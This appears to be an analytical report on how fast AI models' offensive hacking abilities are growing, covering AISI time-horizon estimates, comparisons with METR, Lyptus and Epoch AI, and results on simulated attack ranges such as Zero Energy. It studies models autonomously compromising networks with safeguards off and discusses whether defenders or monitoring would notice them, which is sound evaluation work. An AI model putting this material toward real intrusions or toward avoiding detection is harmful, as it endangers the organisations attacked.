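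Choosing the starting date after seeing the data can make growth look steeper than it is. If models improve in jumps with slower periods between them, a series that begins just before a jump will show a faster rate than the long-run average. A shorter series also contains fewer models, so each has more influence on the result. The 4.7-month figure is best quoted with its starting date, because readers may otherwise assume that it covers the same period as the eight-month figure.

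### Testing the 4.7-month estimate

AISI checked whether the result depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn and fitting the curve again. The same test on the four invented models from earlier, with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 32 minutes, gives these results:

| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 months |
| First (2 minutes) | 3.3 months |
| Second (4 minutes) | 3.9 months |
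| Third (8 minutes) | 3.7 months |
| Fourth (32 minutes) | 5.0 months |

The models at either end have the most influence. Without the fourth, the apparent acceleration disappears and the doubling time returns to five months.

In AISI's real data up to February 2026, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model AISI left out, equivalent to 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth per year respectively. No single model produced the fast trend, and even the longest doubling time is well below eight months.

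The range from 4.1 to 5.0 comes from leaving out one model at a time and is not a confidence interval. It doesn't account for errors that affect several models at once. For example, if the human times for the longer tasks are wrong, the error affects every recent model that solved those tasks.

Such an error could affect the doubling time more than any single model. The 17 months from September 2024 to February 2026 contain 3.6 doublings at the 4.7-month rate. If errors in the human times overstated the newest horizons by a factor of two relative to the oldest, the real growth would be 2.6 doublings and the doubling time would be 6.5 months. If they understated the newest horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would be 3.7 months. A twofold error is possible because most of the human times are estimates.

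AISI lists the small number of models as a concern and says its historical estimates are based on even fewer. The eight-month figure is therefore probably no more reliable than the 4.7-month one, although it covers a longer period.

### The jump in April 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025 and had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview followed a little over six months later. If horizons had grown from 16 minutes at one of AISI's two rates, they would have reached:

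- about 28 minutes with a doubling time of eight months;
- about 40 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

This projection may start too low, because AISI says Sonnet 4.5 was below the hacking frontier. But even if the best model of September 2025 had twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the horizon would have reached only about 80 minutes by April at the faster rate.

A model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would usually fail the longest tasks in AISI's suite. If its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, it would have about a 25% chance on an eight-hour task. Yet under the same token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five.

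AISI plots both models' horizons but doesn't give their values in the text. The horizons may be shorter than the results on long tasks suggest, because the curve also reflects failures on shorter tasks. They are still so far above both trend lines that the gap is similar whichever line is used.

The research group Epoch AI measured the same jump differently in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 hacking tests into one index, which doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, and compared each model with a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

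At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, seven months of progress would multiply a horizon by 2.8, from 40 minutes to a little under two hours. Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of 8 to 12 hours suggests a larger jump on AISI's suite. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though, and over 13 months, Epoch's upper limit, the increase would be nearly sevenfold.

Epoch AI also found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April was much stronger. Part of the jump therefore happened between two versions of one model, within a few months at most, which a chart with one point per model can't show.

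A jump doesn't necessarily mean a faster trend. If Mythos Preview's horizon were three times as long as the old trend predicted, and horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months afterward, the line would be permanently higher but no steeper. If horizons now double every three months, the gap between new models and the old line will keep growing. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The data were insufficient to tell, because the two models came out within weeks of each other, which is too short a time to measure a slope.

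### Why the newest horizons have no reliable upper limit

To estimate a horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing, because the curve's downward slope comes from those failures. If a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, a curve that falls to 80% at 12 hours may fit about as well as one that falls to 80% at 12 days.

Six long tasks also give only a weak lower limit on a model's horizon. A model's attempts at the same task usually have the same result, so it is safer to count six tasks than 30 attempts. If a model has an 80% chance of being able to do each task, it will pass all six about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A perfect score is therefore consistent with an 80% horizon of around ten hours or much longer. A 50% horizon of ten hours is much less likely, since the model would then pass all six less than 2% of the time.

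When AISI resamples its data, some of the random samples contain almost no failures on long tasks, and the horizon calculated from those samples can be extremely long. This produces the large upper error bars that AISI reports for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The suite can't rule out true horizons that long, but the error bars aren't evidence for them.

The token cap has so far kept the method usable, because without it the newest models would fail too few tasks. AISI could lower the cap further so that models fail more tasks, but the horizon would then depend even more on how efficiently a model uses its tokens.

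The suite grew by only one task between April and July 2026, so it doesn't seem to have gained a new set of long tasks. Any doubling time that includes the April models depends heavily on the horizons assigned to them, which may be why AISI gives 4.1 to 5.0 months only for the trend before Mythos Preview.

### Estimates from METR and Lyptus Research

Other researchers have applied METR's method to their own tasks. Their doubling times since 2024 are close to AISI's:

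| Researchers | Kind of task | Success threshold | Models from | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, as calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
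| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The early 2023 start for AISI's November estimate is the one it gives for the 50% horizon.

AISI calculated METR's 4.2-month doubling time from METR's published horizons, starting with o1-preview and leaving out Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, to four months, so that model was much closer to the existing trend on software tasks than on AISI's hacking tasks. The two series also use slightly different models.

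In spring 2026, the AI safety organisation Lyptus Research published *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, a study of offensive hacking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its main results in issue 452 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*. According to Clark (2026), the researchers drew on seven existing tests and collected 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by 10 offensive security professionals. They ran models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from early 2026.

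The tasks vary widely in length. In CyBashBench, one of the seven tests, a model writes a single command from a description of what the command should do. *Think Fast*, which reuses the professionals' times, reports that these tasks take people between one second and six minutes. Tasks this short make it possible to calculate a horizon even for GPT-2. AISI's suite was built for newer models and might not allow this.

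The best models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex, with 3.1 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2's horizon as 30 seconds. Growth from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is 8.6 doublings. Over the seven years from February 2019 to February 2026, that is one doubling every 9.8 months, the same as Lyptus's fitted rate.

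Lyptus calculated both its doubling times from the same tasks and results, so the drop from 9.8 months to 5.7 comes entirely from leaving out the older models. This supports the view that AISI's revision came largely from its new starting date. Lyptus's 5.7-month figure covers models from the start of 2024, several months before AISI's starting point, so it probably includes some of the slower period before reasoning models. That could explain why it is a month longer than AISI's.

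Even the 5.7-month doubling time may be too long for the newest models. Lyptus reported that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, were above both its trend lines. Hacking ability may have started to rise above the trend two months before Mythos Preview, though two models from the same month are weak evidence.

Token budgets had a large effect here too. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. This 3.4-fold increase is about 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated. If older models would have gained less from the extra tokens, as AISI's results suggest, the true doubling time is shorter than 5.7 months. The Lyptus researchers drew the same conclusion.

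An earlier, smaller estimate came from *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). Independent researcher Sean Peters used METR's method on five hacking tests and found a doubling time of about five months. He called it a rough research note, written mainly for his own learning. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), he acknowledged that he had given the models only one attempt at each task. By then he was extending the work with Jack Payne. Their project may have led to the Lyptus study, which used a similar method and many of the same tests, so the two probably shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

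### What the agreement can confirm

The estimates agree much better on growth than on what models could do at a given date. In mid-2025, Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. Going from Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's 3.1 hours in eight months would mean doubling every 1.6 months, a rate no one has claimed. The difference more likely comes from the tasks, the human times, and the number of attempts and tokens each study allowed. A growth rate calculated by combining horizons from different studies is therefore unreliable.

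Because METR and Lyptus found similar growth, AISI's result is unlikely to come from a few badly made tasks or a fault in its software. Lyptus used mostly public tests, whose solutions newer models may have seen in training, but AISI keeps its suite private, so memorised solutions are unlikely to account for most of the growth in both studies.

But all these studies use human time to measure difficulty, fit the same kind of curve, and look at many of the same companies' models, so they could share errors and agree closely while still being wrong. An error of the same percentage in every human time wouldn't change the doubling time. But if human times were overstated by a larger percentage for longer tasks, the length would seem to double faster than it really does, and every study with that error would show the same thing.

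The time a task takes humans could be an unreliable measure of its difficulty for models. If short hacking tasks are all about equally hard for models, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's short software tasks, AISI and Lyptus would both overestimate the growth rate, and their agreement wouldn't rule out this error.

Epoch AI's index avoids this problem because it doesn't use human time, but it shares some of the data. It includes all four of AISI's difficulty levels and AISI's tests of whole attacks, as well as results that Lyptus produced on two of its tests. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources: AISI's simulated attacks, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a set of flawed financial programs from Anthropic. The index therefore gives partly independent evidence of a jump in April 2026, but not of the 4.7-month doubling time.

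Together, the estimates make it likely that time horizons on hacking tasks of this kind doubled every four to six months between 2024 and early 2026. They are weaker evidence for how long those horizons are in minutes or hours.

### Estimates since May 2026

AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time as of early December 2026. In its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI described the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, but it gave no new rate.

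AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models completed its hardest simulated attack, and describes a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. That is stronger than AISI's statement in May that its evidence couldn't show how the pace would change. Completing a harder simulation is good evidence that the models have improved, but one simulation can't show whether horizons are now doubling every five months or every two.

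In May, AISI had only two simulated networks, which it said were too few to estimate time horizons from. It has built more since. According to The Jakarta Post, the latest one took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Five months is slightly longer than the doubling time AISI estimated in February.

The narrow cyber suite has the same problem. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. If horizons keep growing 5.9-fold a year, a task equally hard for the best model a year later would take an expert about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. AISI would need several such tasks, and ideally several experts willing to spend two weeks on each, to measure the trend as well as it could in February 2026.

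## Testing complete attacks on simulated networks

AISI's Trends Report gives success rates on a cyber range with nine flags along the course of an attack. The rates were low on every flag after the first. The best models of the time could complete half of the apprentice-level tasks and a few expert-level ones, so they had many of the skills an attack requires but could rarely use them in sequence.

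In April 2026, a model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network for the first time. By December, two models had completed an attack on a much harder simulated network in every uninterrupted run.

In AISI's earlier ranges, experts linked weaknesses so that each stage of the attack leads to the next. The agent starts with a connection to the network, so the ranges test what an intruder does after gaining initial access. An agent can do well on them without being able to get in from outside.

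### How the chance of failure builds up over many steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has the same chance, p, of completing each one, whatever happened earlier. Its chance of finishing is p^32. If the first failure ends the attempt, the average number of steps it completes is:

average steps = p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
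|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step would almost never finish a range, while one with a 99% chance usually would. A range can therefore go from unsolved to mostly solved in a generation or two of models, even if their success rate on each step rises by only a few percentage points.

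The 96.3% and 98.4% rows match Claude Mythos Preview's two results on AISI's 32-step range, which it finished in three of 10 attempts and later in six of 10. But the percentages partly reflect how finely AISI divided the attack. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the 32 steps form nine milestones. Finishing three of 10 attempts requires an average success rate of only 87% per milestone, and finishing six of 10 requires 94%. The nine flags in the Trends Report may well mark the same milestones.

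The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which is unrealistic. If an agent were certain to complete 31 of the steps and had a 30% chance of completing the other one, it would finish the attack three times in 10. It would be limited by one missing skill, and getting better at the other steps wouldn't help.

An agent can also retry a failed step. If each try has a 70% chance of success and the agent has time for three, it will complete the step about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3^3 ≈ 0.97). A model with a 96% success rate per step may therefore make many mistakes and recover from nearly all of them.

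Other effects make a complete attack harder for the agent. All the steps share one token budget, so an agent that uses too many tokens on the fifth step may run out before the thirtieth. When the scaffold summarises older text, it may drop a password that the agent needs ten steps later. An early mistake can also hinder later steps, for example if the agent crashes a machine that it will need again.

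The security company Irregular has often seen this kind of failure. Its *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test made up of whole attack scenarios, describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between branches, or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. For a model with these weaknesses, such tests seem more likely to overestimate it, since the scores would make the model look more capable of an attack than it is.

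### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which involves exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, obtaining login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The agent uses a simple scaffold and the tools that come with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing.

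AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a complete attack. That would be about 3 million per step if spread evenly, not much more than the 2.5 million AISI allows for one task when it estimates time horizons.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a 2026 paper from AISI, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete this range, but in April 2026 AISI put the figure at 20 hours. The six-hour difference shows how rough these estimates are, but either would make the range longer than any task in the narrow cyber suite.

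The second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It also has ordinary IT sections, so an agent can fail the range without reaching the industrial equipment.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive software in these tests, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. This matters more over 32 steps than on a single task. In the retry example above, an agent that finished the whole attack would fail about 11 tries along the way. If each failed try had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the agent out, the agent would avoid being shut out about 57% of the time (0.95^11). The 5% is hypothetical, but even a fairly inattentive defender could stop many attacks that succeed on an undefended range.

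### Seven models before Mythos Preview

The AISI paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it with the same number of tokens.

No model finished the attack. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take a person only about six of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step, compared with about 48 minutes for each of the remaining 10.

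As on single tasks, progress rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. Raising the budget requires no technical skill, so anyone who can pay for the tokens can do it.

AISI's April post reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, about 60% more than 9.8, presumably because of the larger token budget. Even if each further tenfold increase added about six more steps, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion tokens per attempt to average all 32. A larger budget could improve an existing model's results, but finishing the range at a reasonable cost required a better model.

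On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and never more than three. Earlier models could not reliably complete any.

Some of the averages at large budgets come from few attempts. AISI ran three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million. It didn't run the two oldest models on its chart, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, beyond 10 million tokens.

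### The first completed attacks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In the tests AISI published in April 2026, it succeeded in three of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. It failed Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the IT sections.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of 10 attempts, a result AISI published about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps with 100 million tokens, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder.

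In May, AISI reported results from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10, the first time any model had finished the industrial range. AISI now reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts.

The model finished both Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, and The Last Ones, which has 32, in three of 10 attempts. If the steps on each range were independent and equally hard, this would require a success rate of about 84% per step on Cooling Tower and 96% on The Last Ones. A step on Cooling Tower must therefore be harder for this model, on average. Counting steps is useful for comparing models on one range but not for comparing two ranges.

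The results also give weak evidence that the steps are not equally hard. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in 10 attempts and never finished. If a model had the same chance of passing each step and averaged 16 steps, it would finish about 22% of its attempts and have about a 9% chance of failing all 10. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, but equal chances would predict about 12. Both results suggest that many attempts passed the early steps and then stopped at a few difficult later ones. With so few attempts, this could be chance, but it fits the longer human times for the later steps.

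If so, the jump in April may have come from a few specific improvements. A model that learned to get past two or three difficult steps could go from never finishing to finishing often, even if it performed no better on the other steps.

### How much ten attempts can show

A single success shows that a model can finish a range, but measuring how often it does so takes many more attempts. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, calculated with the exact binomial method, which treats each attempt as independent.

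| Model | Range | Attempts finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, April | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

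The results for GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview give almost no evidence about which was better. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be luck. If one unchanged model had made both sets of 10 attempts and succeeded nine times in total, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The six successes alone wouldn't establish that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it was.

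The average number of steps completed is somewhat more informative, because an attempt that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step three. It still varies a lot between sets of attempts. If every step had the same chance of success and an attempt had a 30% chance of finishing, an average over 10 attempts would have a standard error of nearly four steps. The six-step gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 therefore suggests progress but does not establish it. The stronger evidence of progress is that no earlier model had finished.

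Ranges use far more tokens than single tasks, so AISI can't easily repeat them hundreds of times. In a later exercise, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, which is fewer than nine runs per model on each range if divided evenly. Small samples are likely to remain a problem for this kind of test.

### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not be used to tell the best models apart. On 1 December 2026, it published the first results from a hardened range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

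AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The network has three parts, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system for controlling users and computers. Its protections include:

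- a single sign-on system;
- a workstation reserved for administrators' most sensitive work;
- signed or encrypted traffic between internal machines;
- endpoint protection, software on the machines that detects and blocks malicious activity.

Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI didn't plant a route through the network. In its review, the National Cyber Security Centre found no complete route to the objective, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

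A model that fails The Last Ones has missed a route that AISI knows exists. Zero Energy has no planned route, so if every model had failed it, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. A success is easier to interpret, because the model must have found a route the designers hadn't deliberately included. Without a planned chain of steps, AISI also has no equivalent of "22 of 32" to show how close a failed attempt came.

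The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network but has no login details for the company's systems. It must gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. To prove it has succeeded, it must submit the chief administrator's password in the scrambled form the system stores. AISI told the models this objective but gave them no hints.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

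| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI also started a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra, but an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model cut it short, so leaving that run out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would still give 11 successes in 12 runs.

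GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for a single attempt at the easier range in the spring. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines used this time, and Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives it as the time the model took, but the median run took almost three times as long.

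AISI spent five months building and securing the range's network, but that work takes far longer than attacking a network, even when the attacker is a person. A fairer comparison for the five hours would be the time a skilled human team needed to reach the same objective.

The two Astra models can be compared more directly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 60% lower than its predecessor's, and its median time was about 64% lower. Cost is probably a better measure of how much work each model needed, because time also depends on how quickly the developer's servers respond. At these prices, all 12 runs of the newer model would have cost around $2,000, so cost is not much of an obstacle for an attacker.

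### Behaviour AISI had not seen before

On the earlier ranges, an agent could make a lot of progress by recognising known kinds of weakness and applying known methods. The Astra models' work on Zero Energy was closer to research. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools, and drew on cryptography, communication protocols and the inner workings of operating systems.

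AISI said none of its earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The new design may be part of the reason, since an agent has more need to experiment on a network with no planted weaknesses. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the same objective, so the range did not simply reveal an ability that was already strong enough in older models.

OpenAI places both Astra models at the "Critical" level in its safety framework, a level Anews describes as the ability to develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets without help. AISI concluded that its findings were consistent with this classification.

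Irregular's separate tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest a large but less complete improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on whole attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 single challenges (91%) at least once. The gap between 91% and 59% is partly because solving a challenge at least once is an easier standard than an average success rate, and probably also because linking the skills together is harder than using them separately.

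On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every completed run. Such a jump is unsurprising because an attack made of chained steps succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements on each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. The result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show by how much.

### The starting position and other caveats

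The most important caveat is that a mistake in a router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had intended them to break into outward-facing machines first and use those to reach the internal network. AISI's review had missed the mistake, according to Diario TI.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of the result as an unintended start from "a position of assumed compromise". Security testers use the phrase for exercises in which they assume an intruder is already inside. The models still had no login details and had to overcome the internal defences. But the runs do not show that the models could have got through the outer layer, so they are not evidence of a complete break-in from outside.

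Real networks also have configuration mistakes, and attackers look for them, so a success that depends on one is still some evidence about real attacks. But AISI set out to test a properly secured outer layer, and the mistake prevented it from doing so.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so if it ran on the same faulty version of the range, the mistake alone did not make Zero Energy easy, and the comparison between the three models is still fair. The mistake matters much more for claims about how secure a network these models can defeat.

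The defences were also incomplete. The range had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted over 15 hours, and that much experimenting might have attracted attention on a monitored network. The test was not designed to measure whether a security team would have noticed in time.

AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines, which ran inside other simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets separate from the rest of a computer. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the machines were at least two months out of date. A company that kept these protections on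 and updated promptly would have been a harder target, though many companies do neither.

The models were tested with their own safeguards off and without the monitoring that applies to the public versions. A customer would have to get around both before using a model's abilities in an attack.

Other differences between Zero Energy and a real company could make the test easier or harder. The network is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. It has no real users, so an agent can't trick an employee into opening a malicious file. It also lacks the old, forgotten machines that build up in most companies and often give attackers a way in. A large, untidy network gives an attacker more to search through but also more chances to find a weakness.

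The objective was also narrow, since a model passed by obtaining one administrator credential. It didn't have to find valuable research among thousands of files, copy it out without being noticed, or keep its access after the company reacted. The Last Ones has weaker defences than Zero Energy, but it is harder in one respect because the agent must take the data.

All 12 successes were against a single network. The exact 95% confidence interval is 74% to 100% for 12 of 12, and 72% to 100% for 11 of 11. These intervals estimate how often the models would defeat Zero Energy if AISI ran it again. They don't estimate the share of other hardened networks the models would defeat, because any weakness specific to this one, including the router mistake, was available on every attempt. One attempt at each of 12 different networks would be much better evidence of that share, but at five months each,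 the networks would take a long time to build.

### Why AISI calls the result a minimum

Despite these caveats, AISI considers its findings a conservative estimate of what the two Astra models can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's post as calling them "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI has several reasons to think its tests may understate the models' abilities. Better scaffolding, a larger token budget or a person steering the models might improve their results. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download missing tools. And AISI took the unfamiliar research behaviour as a sign that the models' abilities probably go beyond what it had observed.

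The scores alone support part of this argument. Both Astra models already have the highest possible score on the test, so a better scaffold could make them faster or cheaper but could not raise their success rate.

Still, a result is a minimum only for the conditions under which AISI obtained it. Success on all 12 runs is a reasonable minimum for GPT-6.2 Astra on this network, with the model's safeguards off and nobody watching the network. It isn't a minimum for the harder test AISI had planned, in which the model would have started outside. Nobody has run that test, and the model might have succeeded on all 12 runs or on none. The result could also be higher than a real attacker would achieve against a company with a good security team.

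According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, its chief executive.

AISI at least partly underestimated the models, since progress in 2026 had already outpaced forecasts that AISI kept raising, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April. GPT-6 Astra, which came out five months after Mythos Preview, finished a range that AISI considers significantly harder.

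AISI presumably made its prediction about the network it meant to build, but the models attacked one with a mistake in its router. That mistake may partly explain why they succeeded sooner than predicted. The original forecast would look less mistaken if models needed another six months to complete the attack on a corrected range, but if they completed it immediately, that would show the error had made little difference.

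### What a harder test would need

In the next version, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly, and to test both attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it. Comparing the two would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in. AISI also plans to test models from other companies, which would show whether the ability is specific to OpenAI's models.

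Neither change would by itself add a human opponent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests probably now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and their results depend on how skilled and alert the defenders are.

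AISI said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no one to respond. Adding defenders would also make small samples a bigger problem, because by the twelfth run the same team would have learned what to look for. AISI would need either new defenders for each run or a way to account for what the team had learned.

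## Judging what the results say about real intrusions

AISI's tests show what a model can do to a target that AISI prepared, with nobody trying to stop it. A real intruder meets obstacles that the tests leave out, but may also have advantages that the tested models lack. Some omissions therefore make the danger look greater than it is, and others make it look smaller:

| What the tests leave out | How the danger looks as a result | Reason |
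|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Too great | On the ranges, the agent starts with a connection to the network |
| Active defenders | Too great | Nobody watches for the agent or shuts it out |
| The cost of being noticed | Too great, especially for attacks that depend on secrecy | A clumsy attempt costs the agent only tokens |
| Cloud services and untidy networks | Could be either | There is more to search, but also more to find |
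| Safeguards on public models | Too great, for now | Ordinary customers face refusals that AISI's test versions often lack |
| The attacker's skill and aims | Too small | A person can steer the model, pick an easier target or settle for a different kind of damage |

### Getting in

According to National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited a public-facing application, exploited a remote service, sent phishing messages or misused a valid account. AISI's narrow cyber suite tests skills that help with the first two, such as web exploitation. Phishing and account misuse usually depend on deceiving employees or getting their passwords, and a simulated network has no real employees.

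Leaving out the stage of gaining initial access overstates what a model could do entirely on its own. The omission matters less when the attacker already has a stolen password, because the attack then starts roughly where AISI's ranges do. In April, AISI accordingly judged that Claude Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had gained access to them.

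### Being noticed

Defenders who watched for the agent would lower its scores, but nobody has published a good measure of how much. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides some evidence from a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several frontier models to attack a test copy of the Institute's cloud-based research platform. The copy had the same monitoring as the live version. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Whether a company notices an AI intruder may therefore depend heavily on which monitoring it has bought and whether anyone reads the alerts.

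An agent also has to risk detection to learn about a system. When the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview, losing access to the running system hurt the model's results more than losing the source code did, even when the flaw was entirely in the code, according to The Decoder. In AISI's exercise, models that only read source code reported many flaws as serious that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Trying a suspected flaw on a live system shows whether it can be exploited, but may set off an alarm. AISI's tests let an agent run as many of these checks as its tokens allow.

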